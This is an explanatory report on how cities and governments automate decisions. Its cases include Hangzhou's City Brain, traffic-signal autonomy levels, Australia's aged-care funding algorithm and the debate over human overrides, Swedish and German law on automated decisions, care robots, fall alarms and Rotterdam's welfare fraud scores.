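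Officials can also choose an abusive objective. In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou feared a run on a troubled bank and turned its customers' health codes red, which confined them to their homes. The software enforced the restriction as designed, but the officials' purpose had nothing to do with health. The public outcry came after people had already lost their freedom of movement.

#### Version 3.0

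In April 2025 Hangzhou announced plans for City Brain 3.0, which it wants to make an "urban intelligent entity". Zhu, writing for a Hangzhou news site, in effect defines the term as an autonomous system that learns. When the plans were announced, the platform already covered 25 areas of work and monitored 475 indicators of the city's condition.

Zhu's examples are much less ambitious than the definition. One is a mental health adviser modelled on a leading sleep doctor, which handles about 17,000 consultations a day with a claimed accuracy of 90%. Another is a civil affairs assistant that cuts the average consultation from ten minutes to less than one. Both give advice, and neither controls a traffic light or grants a benefit. A city that wanted to copy version 3.0 should ask for a list of the decisions it makes without a person, because the name would fit an advice service as well as a system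 that runs the streets.

### Grading signals by the human work that remains

*Quantifying Autonomy Levels of Traffic Signal Control Within Autonomous Traffic Systems* (2025), a study in the journal *Systems*, tries to measure how much people still do at each level of automation. At L0, people set the timings. An L1 system assists them and requests help when it can't handle a situation, an L2 system runs the signals except in emergencies, and an L3 system handles every situation. The study puts "human involvement" at 86% for L0, 67% for L1, 37% for L2 and 13% for L3.

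These look like shares of working time, but nobody timed any staff. The researchers derived them from the opinions of 20 experts:

1. The experts compared tasks and technologies in pairs and rated how much more important one was than the other. This method, the analytic hierarchy process, gave decision-making a weight of 0.55, data transmission 0.30 and data collection 0.15.
2. They then scored each technology at each of the four levels. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them so that the best level got 1 and the worst got 0.
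3. A second method, TOPSIS, measured how far each level was from an imaginary system with all the best scores and from one with all the worst.
4. The researchers turned the two distances into an autonomy score, and treated whatever was missing from 100% as human involvement.

The formula in the last step is

autonomy score = distance from worst ÷ (distance from best + distance from worst)

A system that was 2 units from the best and 3 from the worst would score 3 ÷ 5, or 60%, and the researchers would report 40% human involvement. L1 scored 33%, so they reported 67% human involvement for it.

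The best and worst scores come from the systems being compared, so the result depends on which systems are included. If the researchers had left out L0, L1 would have scored worst on most of the technologies. Its autonomy score would have dropped and its "human involvement" would have risen, even though nobody would have had more work to do. The researchers also tried the model on an intersection in Shanghai, where it rated the system halfway between L1 and L2. Three engineers gave the same rating, which shows only that one group of experts agreed with another.

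The study also includes counts of manual interventions, which are more useful than a grade. In 2024, signals in Hohhot labelled "intelligent autonomous" still needed more than 3,000 manual timing changes a year. After an upgrade at an intersection in Shenzhen, staff interventions fell from six an hour to one, and the average morning delay fell from 58 to 39 seconds. Any city can keep a log of such interventions.

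The researchers divide the last 13% into 5% for emergencies, 6% for maintenance and 2% for public policy, such as longer greens on main roads during the Spring Festival holiday. Choosing the objective falls under public policy, the smallest share, yet one instruction to favour buses over cars could affect every green light for a year. A city could therefore hand over nearly all the work of running its signals and still make the most important decision. It could also let a supplier's default setting determine the objective, even if its own staff still did maintenance such as cleaning the cameras.

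## Judging automated care for older people

A care budget set too low can leave an older person without enough help to wash or eat safely for months, and she may be too ill or confused to complain. By comparison, a badly timed traffic signal delays a driver by a minute or two.

Authorities can delegate the decision about how much care a person gets, or part of the care itself, such as lifting her out of bed, keeping her company or watching for a fall. Evidence about one is nearly useless for judging the other, since a country could allocate its care money well and still waste it on bedroom sensors.

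The best-documented formula for allocating care belongs to Australia's national government. It is relevant to cities because councils in many countries also assess older people and divide a limited budget among them.

### How Australia sets home-care funding

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for older people's care in their own homes. Since 1 November 2025, software has set the amount. An assessor visits or phones the applicant and enters the applicant's answers into a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm then assigns a funding level, and another assigns a priority, which affects how soon the money arrives.

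The health department objects when journalists call this software AI. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question*, the department describes it as a "classification algorithm" that applies rules written into the aged care regulations. By that description, the software is automated rather than autonomous, but it still has more authority over people's lives than most autonomous systems do.

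The questionnaire covers daily activities, cognition, mental and social wellbeing, frailty and medical conditions, as the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) Live Trial Final Report 2023* (2024) explains (the department has since changed its name). It contains 11 clinically validated tests, and assessors use whichever ones apply. The scoring is harder to find out about. The clearest account is in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers that it released under freedom-of-information law. They describe three layers:

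1. what the person can and can't do for herself
2. how well the help she already has meets those needs
3. "compounding factors" that make her case more complex than others with the same abilities and the same help.

Under the second layer, a woman whose daughter comes every day can presumably get less than a woman with nobody. That directs money to people who are alone, but it also makes the result depend on the daughter staying healthy.

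The third layer uses regression equations, which give each factor a numerical weight. In an invented example, an applicant has 44 points from the first two layers, and level 5 starts at 55. Frequent falls add 5 points and memory loss adds 8, so she reaches 57 and gets level 5. If the designers had given memory loss only 4 points, she would have 53 and get level 4. She couldn't have checked this in the regulations, which set out the first two layers but not the equations. In October 2025 an official wrote in an email that outside experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". A year later the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, called it a "technological black box". Both were probably right, because the equations were possible to follow but hardly anyone had them.

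On 6 October 2026 the department published information about the classification algorithm. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman welcomed this but said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce assessment results. Whether they can is a sensible test of openness. A family's adviser should be able to take the answers an assessor recorded and work out the same level as the algorithm on a spreadsheet.

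The result places a person at one of eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, a person placed one level too low loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. The priority decision can make an even bigger difference. People in the urgent category always start with full funding, but others may get interim funding of 60%, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home* (2025). At the top level, that is about A$46,900 a year, or A$31,200 less than the approved amount.

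### Removing the override

Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports that early departmental guidance said assessors would have an override. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate hearing learned that the government had decided against it before the 2024–25 budget. The department's papers include a script for phoning assessment organisations on the eve of the launch about "a few important changes" in the manual it was publishing that day. The script describes the new limits on overriding as a clarification, but the accompanying list of likely questions includes "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement".

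Assessors may still override the software to recommend residential care or one of several short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, but they may not change a person's level of continuing home support from, say, 3 to 4. Although the programme is meant to help people stay at home, an assessor who thinks the software has set someone's level too low may recommend a nursing home but not a higher level of home support. There is no exception for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, although assessors can choose tests designed for them.

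In Australia, an official called an assessment delegate formally makes every decision, but the regulations don't let the delegate approve any level other than the one the formula gives. Ministers and officials can rewrite the formula, so in practice the country has a human in command rather than a human in the loop. An applicant who disagrees has 28 days to ask the department for a review.

### The case for a fixed formula

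The department argues that people with similar needs should get the same money wherever they live and whoever assesses them. This argument is stronger than its critics usually admit. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, a critical essay, counts the system among several promoted as fairer than fallible human judgement. Officials without firm rules can differ widely, as the Dallas disability judges did. The department also says that aged-care funding is limited, and under a fixed budget, raising one person's level leaves less for others. Assessors might also override the system mostly for applicants whose children can argue their case well.

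The formula, however, is consistent only in giving the same score to the same answers. One assessor may record that a woman with stiff hands "needs some help" with dressing, and another that she manages alone, and the software will give her different scores. Much of the judgement in an assessment happens before the software receives the answers. The Ombudsman found that the department hadn't checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in the Guardian. Assessors with different skills will record different answers. The department could measure how much the answers differ by having two assessors each assess the same few hundred people.

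The software also does little to shorten the wait for an assessor. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days. An assessor still has to visit or phone each of them, which takes longer than choosing a level afterwards.

### What the 2023 trial tested

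The department's main evidence is a trial that ran from 17 April to 28 July 2023, in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments with a prototype of the questionnaire. The trial's purpose was to collect data for building the classification system, so it couldn't show whether the finished system would give people the right level.

The department hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to review the data. Taylor Fry advised that such systems should "operate without direct funding implications for a period before full implementation", which amounts to shadow running. It assumed that a person might still make the final funding decision, and said that judging whether the software could work without that person was outside its scope. It also urged the department not to rely on its opinion alone, but the government later removed the person from the final decision.

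Taylor Fry also found that the data included few results from some tests. Fewer than 3% of the assessments included the depression scale or either of the two incontinence scales, so each had at most about 660 completed tests. Assessors also seldom used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. The reviewers thought that few participants had needed the depression and incontinence scales, which is plausible. But a model built on so few cases is based on little information about people who do need them.

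The department replies that more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 led to further changes in the algorithm. That sounds closer to the trial period Taylor Fry wanted. The Ombudsman objected that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, no outside professional had audited the actual results before launch. Senator David Pocock complained that the department hadn't given a batch of outcomes to clinicians for independent assessment. This is why critics claim that nobody ever trialled the algorithm, even though the department cites 22,002 trial assessments.

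The Hindustan Times commentary raises the deeper problem that Australia's designers based the formula on experts' estimates of how much support a given set of answers deserved. Ideally, they would have found out what care people with different needs received and which amounts led to good results. The formula may therefore only repeat the experts' opinions, right or wrong. The commentary also argues that each of the 11 tests has an error rate and that the errors compound when the tests are combined. This is only partly true, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. More seriously, it suggests that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would. Errors of that kind don't cancel out, but the commentary gives no figures for the gap.

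### What the review figures can and can't show

Liao reports 989 requests for review since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. If the 989 had arrived by early June 2026, when the department counted the results, the monthly rate had risen about tenfold. Some of that could be due to publicity. The department had finalised 606 of the requests:

| Result | Requests | Share of 606 |
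|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for in these categories | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers changed 132 of the 224 cases they decided on the merits, or 59%. This figure is not the algorithm's error rate for all applicants, because the people who ask for a review are the ones who think they have been treated badly.

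Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, and reviewers consider 100 requests and change 59 of those decisions. If 1,000 of all the decisions were wrong, about 6% of the people affected got a correction. If 20,000 were wrong, only 0.3% did. Reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they reviewed in both cases, so that rate doesn't show whether the system fails 1 person in 100 or 1 in 5. At the previous year's pace of 200,000 assessments, 989 requests would be fewer than 1% of decisions. That may be because most people are content, but it may also be because people with dementia and no relatives don't write to the department within 28 days.

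If the reviewers have to apply the same regulations, they can correct a wrong or missing answer but not a bad weight in the formula. Some of the 132 changes may then reflect assessors' mistakes, and some of the 92 people who lost may be those the formula disadvantages most.

The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm* reports that Greg Pugh, a department official, told senators that assessors' most common complaint was "less about the outcome and more about the ability to override". Assessors who were happy with the outcomes would have little reason to want an override, though Pugh may have meant the remark as reassurance.

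### The Ombudsman, the Senate and the government

The Ombudsman's investigation of automated aged care assessments was announced in April 2026, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). Iain Anderson, the Ombudsman, published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, hadn't explained to the public how answers become results, and had failed to follow two recommendations from the inquiry into Robodebt, the government's earlier automated debt scheme. Quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he said a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", and that the department might still not understand the legal framework it had created.

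He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often people got a wrong one, and neither the department nor its critics have such a measurement. Orange City Life reports that he described many outcomes as inappropriate, but without testing the results he could only be judging the cases that reached him. His report is still strong evidence about the law, the explanations and the supervision of assessors.

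Individual cases suggest where the errors may lie. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint in the report from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs. The system assigned her a wait of ten to eleven months. In June the government created a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. A person with this disease may get a moderate score today and be unable to stand in three months. This looks like a correlated error, since an assessment of present abilities will underestimate the urgency for everyone who is declining fast. The separate pathway is a reasonable remedy, but it helps only people with a disease for which somebody has already noticed the problem.

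One of Anderson's ten recommendations was for a law that would let a delegate substitute another decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its escalation process for complex cases. According to Liao, assessors in that process can change the system's inputs, but the algorithm still determines the funding. Assessors could learn from this which answers produce the funding level they want. An open override with a written reason would at least keep the records accurate.

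In October the government announced a process for reviewing exceptional cases, which it expects to start in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, had said in March that the tool was "doing a good job". After the Ombudsman's report, he and the health minister conceded that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right".

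The opposition wants to go further. Senator Anne Ruston's bill would let qualified assessors vary the result, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm got it wrong. The case for letting assessors vary the result assumes that their changes would mostly be improvements, which needs its own evidence. In November 2026 a Senate committee made 19 recommendations in an interim report and called for a change in the law, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC News story. Labor senators held back their views until the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry by a year.

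An override wouldn't shorten the queue. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026, and more than 6,400 had died while waiting for funding, according to figures from earlier in the year. One member of parliament said the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. Rae blamed providers' lack of capacity. If he is right, money isn't always what is lacking, which weakens the argument that a generous assessor takes funding from someone else.

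### Arkansas and Japan

Arkansas, again not a city, tried something similar in 2016. Nurses had judged how many hours of home help disabled and older people on the state's Medicaid programme should get. The state replaced their judgement with a formula that sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, though her condition hadn't improved.

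Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that a software supplier had used a version of the formula that ignored diabetes problems, and that a separate coding mistake about cerebral palsy had affected hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours of care. The mistakes came out because Legal Aid lawyers sued and made the formula's designer go through the calculations. Without the lawsuit, people with cerebral palsy might well have gone on getting too few hours, and the nurses could not have added any. In 2018 a state judge stopped Arkansas from using the method because officials hadn't given the public proper notice of it. Like the Australian Ombudsman, the judge didn't decide whether the formula was a good one.

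A city buying such software should assume that it will contain bugs, and should want someone present who can say that 32 hours is absurd. This holds even if, as defenders of formulas could argue, these were bugs and a correct version would have been fairer than the nurses.

Japan's municipalities have run the country's long-term care insurance under national rules since 2000, and software has been part of it from the start. A municipal investigator goes through 74 questions with the applicant. The program then estimates how many minutes of care the applicant needs each day by comparing the answers with a study that recorded, minute by minute over 48 hours, the care given to about 3,500 people in institutions. An estimate of 25 to 32 minutes puts the applicant in the lowest of seven levels, and 110 minutes or more in the highest.

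A committee of health and welfare professionals, appointed by the municipality, then reads the estimate together with a doctor's opinion and the investigator's written notes, and can raise or lower the level. Early versions of the program underestimated the needs of people with dementia who could still walk, because they needed supervision more than physical help. Committees could correct this case by case until the government revised the program. In Australia, the assessor's notes can't change the level.

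This makes Japan's decisions slower and less consistent. By law, applicants should normally get a decision within 30 days, but the average in 2022 was about 40. Some municipalities' committees also change the program's results far more often than others do, which brings back some of the inconsistency that Australia wanted to remove. Even so, the Japanese arrangement seems the better one for a city to copy, although nobody has directly compared the two systems' accuracy. A municipality can see the inconsistency and work on it, whereas a fixed formula's mistakes about an unusual illness may stay hidden until enough families complain.

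### Companion robots

There is a different kind of evidence for the machines that carry out care, including some proper trials. The most studied companion robot is Paro, a furry Japanese seal that moves and makes noises when someone strokes it. In 2017 Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a trial of Paro involving 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. For ten weeks, some homes gave residents a Paro for 15 minutes three times a week, some gave them the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the rest carried on as usual.

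In video recordings, residents with a working Paro robot seal showed more pleasure and less agitation than those who had usual care. They looked at the seal and talked to it more than residents who had a switched-off one, but their mood was no better. Scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ between any of the groups. A soft toy may therefore provide most of the benefit at a tiny fraction of the price, and a trial without the switched-off seal would have led readers to credit the robot with that benefit.

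New York State has no such comparison. Its Office for the Aging has handed out more than 800 units of ElliQ, a tabletop device that starts conversations, suggests exercises and reminds people to take their medicine. In 2023 the office announced a 95% reduction in loneliness, but the figure appears to be the share of users who said the device helped, not a measured drop in loneliness. People who agree to try a free device and keep it are likely to speak well of it, and some would have felt less lonely after the installer's visit alone. The device may still work, and the office could find out by giving half of the next batch of applicants their ElliQ six months later than the rest.

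Anthropologist James Wright watched staff use Paro, a robotic seal, in a Japanese care home and describes the results in his 2023 book *Robots Won't Save Japan*. One resident became so attached to the robot that she refused to eat or go to bed without it. Another kept trying to skin it. Staff had to supervise residents with the robot, which used up some of the time it was meant to save.

### Lifting aids and staff

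Japan has a serious reason to want machines that do physical care work. The government estimates that the country will need about 570,000 more care workers in 2040 than it had in 2022, and lifting people injures many current workers.

The care home Wright studied also tried Hug, a machine that helps a person move from a bed to a wheelchair. Staff gave it up within days because wheeling it from room to room took longer than lifting by hand. One home's experience with one early model doesn't prove that lifting machines fail, but it shows why a showroom demonstration is poor evidence. Staff on a busy morning won't use a machine that adds four minutes to every transfer, even if it protects their backs.

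A study by Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka (2021) is more encouraging. They used data on about 860 Japanese nursing homes and compared areas with more and less generous subsidies for robots. This helps to separate the effect of the robots from the greater likelihood that well-run homes will buy them. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers, mainly on flexible contracts, and had less difficulty keeping staff. Regular staff also earned less per month, which the researchers read as a sign of a lighter workload, though the workers may not have seen it that way.

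Robots have not replaced the staff of Japanese nursing homes so far, but governments may still use them to justify lower staffing. Since 2024, some Japanese care facilities that use monitoring technology and reorganise their work have been allowed to operate with 10% fewer staff than the usual minimum of one for every three residents who need care. They must first run a trial of at least three months and show that care has not worsened and staff workload has not increased. A council that wants a similar saving in its own homes could set the same condition.

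### Fall alarms and the problem of false alerts

Fall detectors are the most common form of home monitoring, and makers usually test them on volunteers who fall onto mats. In 2012 Fabio Bagalà and colleagues tested 13 detection methods on recordings of 29 real falls, and the methods caught only 57% on average. They also produced between 3 and 85 false alarms over a day of ordinary movement. Detectors have surely improved since, and some now use radar or cameras instead of a sensor on the body, but a city should still ask for results from real falls in people's homes.

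Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms, because falls are rare. Suppose a city gives 1,000 people devices that each catch 90% of falls and raise one false alarm a week. If each person falls twice a year, the control room gets 1,800 genuine alarms and 52,000 false ones, so about 97% of alarms are false. At ten minutes each, answering them takes nearly 9,000 hours a year, which is more than five full-time jobs. The city can reduce the number of alarms by making the devices less sensitive, but then more people lie on the floor unnoticed. The city, not the supplier, should decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed fall.

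The largest trial of home monitoring, run with councils and health services in Cornwall, Kent and the London borough of Newham, gave disappointing results. Adam Steventon and colleagues (2013) followed about 2,600 people with social care needs for a year. Some got telecare, a set of alarms and sensors linked to a monitoring centre, and the others had their usual services. About 47% of the telecare group and 49% of the other group went into hospital, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A later English trial, ATTILA, randomly assigned 495 people with dementia to either a full package of such technology or a basic one. The full package did not significantly delay their move into a care home.

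These trials measured admissions, so alarms could still be useful in other ways. A woman who spends ten minutes on the kitchen floor instead of ten hours may go to hospital either way, and many people value the reassurance. But a city that expects telecare to pay for itself by keeping people out of hospitals and care homes can't rely on this research.

Monitoring can also automate more decisions than anyone intended. When a sensor sends an alarm, a worker may still decide whether to visit. But if the city cancels evening visits because the sensor is there, the lack of an alarm automatically means that nobody comes. The older person may be frightened or may not have eaten for days, and a fall detector won't pick up either problem.

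### Privacy, consent and company

Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robot pets comfort people only by deceiving them about what they are holding, and that it is wrong to offer deception in place of care. The Paro trial weakens the first claim, because a toy that could not fool anyone did nearly as well. People of all ages enjoy things they know are artificial. But the objection is strong in the case of someone in the later stages of dementia who believes the robot seal is alive and worries about feeding it.

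Their second concern, lost human contact, is harder to answer. Home care consists of washing, dressing and heating up soup, but for some people the care worker is also the only visitor. If a council replaces four of such a person's seven weekly half-hour visits with a monitor, their time in company falls from 3.5 hours a week to 1.5. The council's accounts will show the saving but not the lost company, because the council never paid for conversation. Supporters reply that machines free staff to spend more time talking. That is possible, and a city can check whether it happens by recording each person's hours of contact before and after the change.

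Where a care service can't fill its vacancies, the choice may be between a machine and nobody. Some people would also prefer a machine for intimate tasks. A man who can get to the toilet at night with a mechanical lift doesn't have to wait for a stranger, and may see that as dignity rather than neglect. In *Granny and the robots* (2012), Amanda and Noel Sharkey accept that robots can give older people more independence, but warn that they could also lose human contact, privacy and control over their own lives. Much depends on who operates the machine, since a lift that the man controls adds to his freedom, while a device that alerts his daughter whenever he opens the front door reduces it.

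Privacy depends on details that a contract can specify. A pressure mat registers that someone has left her bed, while a camera also records whether she was undressed, who was with her, including care workers and friends, and what they said. If both detect falls about equally well, the city should buy the mat. South Korean local governments have given thousands of older people who live alone a talking doll, Hyodol, which can alert a welfare worker when it detects no movement. People may confide in the doll, so it matters who can listen and how long the supplier keeps the recordings.

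Dementia can change a person's ability to consent to monitoring. A woman may agree to a sensor in March, forget about it by June, and be terrified in September by a voice coming from the wall, though her signature is still valid on paper. Relatives can speak for her, but they have their own interests, and a camera that reassures her son may do nothing for her. English law offers a useful standard in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which requires anyone who decides for a person without capacity to act in her best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would do. To apply this standard, a city should ask people about monitoring while they can still answer and record what they would refuse. It should also check how they react to the device once it is in place. If a woman keeps unplugging it, the city should count that as a refusal, even if she can no longer explain why.

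## Deciding which municipal decisions may be automated

Australia's government wrote most of its care formula into national regulations before letting software set anyone's funding. Cities can rarely do that because they work under laws passed by a national or state parliament, and those laws often name the committee or official who must make a decision. A city must therefore check whether it may let software decide before it assesses how well the software would perform.

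### Trelleborg and the power to delegate

In 2017 Trelleborg, a Swedish municipality of about 40,000 people, became the first in the country to let software decide applications for social assistance, the payment for people who can't support themselves. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* (2020) describes the process. A caseworker meets each new applicant in person. The applicant must then reapply every month. If she does so online, the software compares her income and expenses with the previous month's, checks them against records from seven agencies, and decides. If her situation has changed significantly, it passes the case to a caseworker instead. Like Australia's formula, the system was simple and had a lot of authority, and it settled about one in three reapplications.

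Decisions that could take two days now took less than a minute. According to Trelleborg's entry with OECD OPSI, an observatory of public-sector innovation, the whole reform cut processing times by 90%. Eticas Foundation reports that the number of caseworkers fell from 11 to 3. The software settled a third of reapplications, so it can't have replaced eight caseworkers on its own, and much of the reduction must have come from reorganising the work. The municipality also paid out less. More people may have found jobs, or some who were entitled to help may have stopped applying, and the lower total can't be used to tell which happened.

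Swedish law gave these decisions to a committee of local politicians, which could delegate them to an employee. Trelleborg and its lawyers thought this also allowed delegation to software. According to AlgorithmWatch, everyone else who assessed the question disagreed. State agencies had been free to automate decisions since 2018, so the same program could have been lawful at a state agency but not in a municipality.

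Arnelid (2021), in *Robothandläggare i socialtjänsten*, counts 17 municipalities with automated case processing by the end of 2019, but only Trelleborg let the software decide. When Kungsbacka brought in the Trelleborg model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest, even though the town had not automated the decision itself. They doubted that full automation was legal and objected to moving financial aid from social services to the employment department, where staff might miss problems such as a neglected child.

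#### What the 2022 law changed

Sweden's parliament settled the main legal argument in 2022 by amending the Local Government Act. Under Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i kommunallagen (2017:725)* (2022), a committee may delegate a case or a group of cases to an "automated decision function". It may not delegate, to a person or to software, decisions about a service's goals or quality, or decisions about individuals that raise questions of principle or are otherwise of major importance.

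Software also may not decide cases about procurement or about schemes that let residents choose among approved providers. The same ban covers cases that nobody can appeal and those where a court can review only whether the decision was legal. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i kommunallagen (2017:725)* (2023) extended the ban to a related type of supplier scheme from January 2024.

The two bans about appeals are useful because they limit software to decisions that a higher body can correct. In an ordinary Swedish administrative appeal, that body can replace a bad decision with a better one, while in a legality review the court can only strike it down.

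The Swedish government's bill *Prop. 2021/22:125* suggests that automation may suit cases where the rules for granting an application are clear and the applicant has supplied all the information. It also describes a common design in state agencies, where software approves applications that meet the requirements and staff handle the rest.

Akademikerförbundet SSR, a union that represents social workers, wanted the law to specify when AI was unsuitable. Researchers at Linköping University wanted the full council to decide on any delegation to software, because it differs in kind from delegation to a colleague. The government rejected both ideas. It preferred to let practice settle which cases are suitable, and stressed that the committee stays responsible and can take back a case before it is decided or end the delegation. A fixed list might well have become outdated quickly. But the researchers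 had a point, since a software error can affect many more cases than one clerk's carelessness.

The new law also did not automatically permit what Trelleborg had been doing. The inquiry behind the bill had found that some social services legislation sets requirements for the investigator or the process that limit what can be delegated to software, so a committee still has to check each type of case. Sundsvall, another municipality, began with transport for school pupils. Its *Automatiserade beslut för elevresor* (2022) confines automation to cases with clear rules, and the first question in its *Checklista för bedömning av automatiserat beslutsfattande* is whether one of the legal bans applies.

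### Decisions that leave room for judgement

Germany's main statutory limit is Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* reproduces. An authority may issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation".

Suppose a city must issue a resident's parking permit to anyone who lives in the zone, owns the car and pays the fee, and must refuse everyone else. Two honest clerks with the same correct file must reach the same decision, so a program can replace them without changing the outcome.

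Suppose the city "may" pay a grant if refusing it would cause "undue hardship". A man's washing machine has broken. He has €400 in savings, a child who wets the bed, and a sister across town who owns a machine. An official first has to judge whether his hardship is undue. If it is, she has discretion over whether to pay, how much, and on what terms. German courts sometimes also give an authority latitude in the first step, when it judges whether a vague condition applies. This latitude is called a margin of appreciation.

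Some decisions pass this legal test but are still too difficult for a program. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, give the example of a "prevailing public interest". A court can fully review how an authority interprets this term, so the authority has no special latitude, but nobody can reduce the term to a calculation.

Even when a statute says "may", an official can have no discretion left in a particular case because only one outcome is lawful, and automation may then be allowed. Internal guidelines are a borderline case. A city might tell its staff to pay €300 to any family whose washing machine breaks and whose income is below a certain limit. A program could apply that guideline perfectly, but it would refuse a family with three sick children whose income is €5 above the limit, whereas an official could make an exception.

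Lupita Svensson, a social work researcher at Lund University, told AlgorithmWatch that Swedish decisions on financial aid had already moved from individual assessment towards general rules over twenty years, and that turning the law into code made the change obvious. Ranerup, in *Digital discretion*, likewise finds that caseworkers and software together redefine the practice of social assistance. When a city automates a decision, whoever writes the rules still exercises judgement, but does so once for everybody. A council can at least debate a written rule in public.

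#### How much Germany has automated

German authorities have made little use of section 35a. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name only a few examples, including broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration. They also mention traffic lights, which German lawyers class as general administrative orders, so cities have been issuing automated decisions for decades.

The rules for tax and social benefits are looser and allow full automation unless something about the individual case calls for an official. Tax office software picks out unusual returns for staff to check. Staff also check some returns at random, and taxpayers can use a special section of the form to ask for a person to handle theirs. Bavaria's 2022 digital law leaves out the ban on automating discretionary decisions. It requires authorities to check their decision algorithms regularly for objectivity, appropriateness and cost,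 and to offer advice and hearings offline.

Section 35a is easier to apply than Bavaria's rule, since a lawyer can read a statute and see whether it grants discretion. But it also stops a city from automating a harmless approval if an official could in theory have refused it. The German government plans to put a bill developing the Administrative Procedure Act to the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026 (Bundesregierung, 2026). In Austria, a draft law published on the Parlament Österreich website would add fully automated decisions to general procedure law.

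German law puts few limits on software that only advises, but the European Court of Justice has narrowed what counts as advice. In a case about Schufa, a German credit-scoring company, it held that a score counts as an automated decision if a bank relies on it heavily to refuse a loan. A city whose officials use scores could face the same question, and it would need records of how often officials disagreed with the scores.

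### How fraud scoring works

Cities that pay benefits can investigate only some of the people who receive them, and a fraud score helps them choose whom. Developers start with files on past investigations, which list facts about each person and whether investigators found a problem. A program looks for combinations of facts that often accompanied a problem, then uses them to give every current recipient a score. The city sets a threshold, and officials consider investigating the people who score above it.

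The threshold for investigating someone usually depends more on the number of investigators than on the strength of the evidence. Suppose a city has 30,000 benefit recipients, of whom 1,500 (5%) receive money they shouldn't, and staff can investigate 1,000 people a year. If they picked names at random, they would find about 50 cases. With a score twice as good as chance, they would find 100, but 900 people who did nothing wrong would still have to hand over bank statements and answer questions about their private lives, and 1,400 cases would go undetected.

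A program can misjudge risk even if every file it was trained on is accurate. In another invented city, 5% of men and 5% of women are overpaid. Investigators picked 400 men at random and found 20 cases, or 5%. They investigated only 20 women, all after a tip from a neighbour, and found 8 cases, or 40%. A program trained on these files could rate women as eight times as risky as men, although the gap arose because investigators tend to find more cases when they follow up a tip.

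The city can solve this problem by investigating a few hundred randomly chosen people each year. It then learns how common overpayment is in each group and whether the score predicts overpayment better than chance. Random selection means investigating some people the city has no reason to suspect, but so does using the score.

### Rotterdam's risk scores

Rotterdam used such a model on its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients from 2017. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, found that the consultancy Accenture helped build the model, which used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, marital status, language skills and caseworkers' subjective impressions. According to PS News (2023), the city trained it on 12,707 earlier investigations.

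City officials considered the scores when they chose whom to investigate, so the software didn't stop anyone's benefits by itself. But an investigation can lead to someone losing benefits, and recipients couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. External auditors objected to this secrecy and warned that some of the data could bias the results, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city paused the model in 2021 while it worked on an update.

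Lighthouse Reports and WIRED then obtained the model and its training data under freedom-of-information law, which let the reporters run realistic tests with anonymised data about residents (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). The reporters concluded that the model was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that being a woman, speaking little Dutch or seeming shy to a social worker counted against a person.

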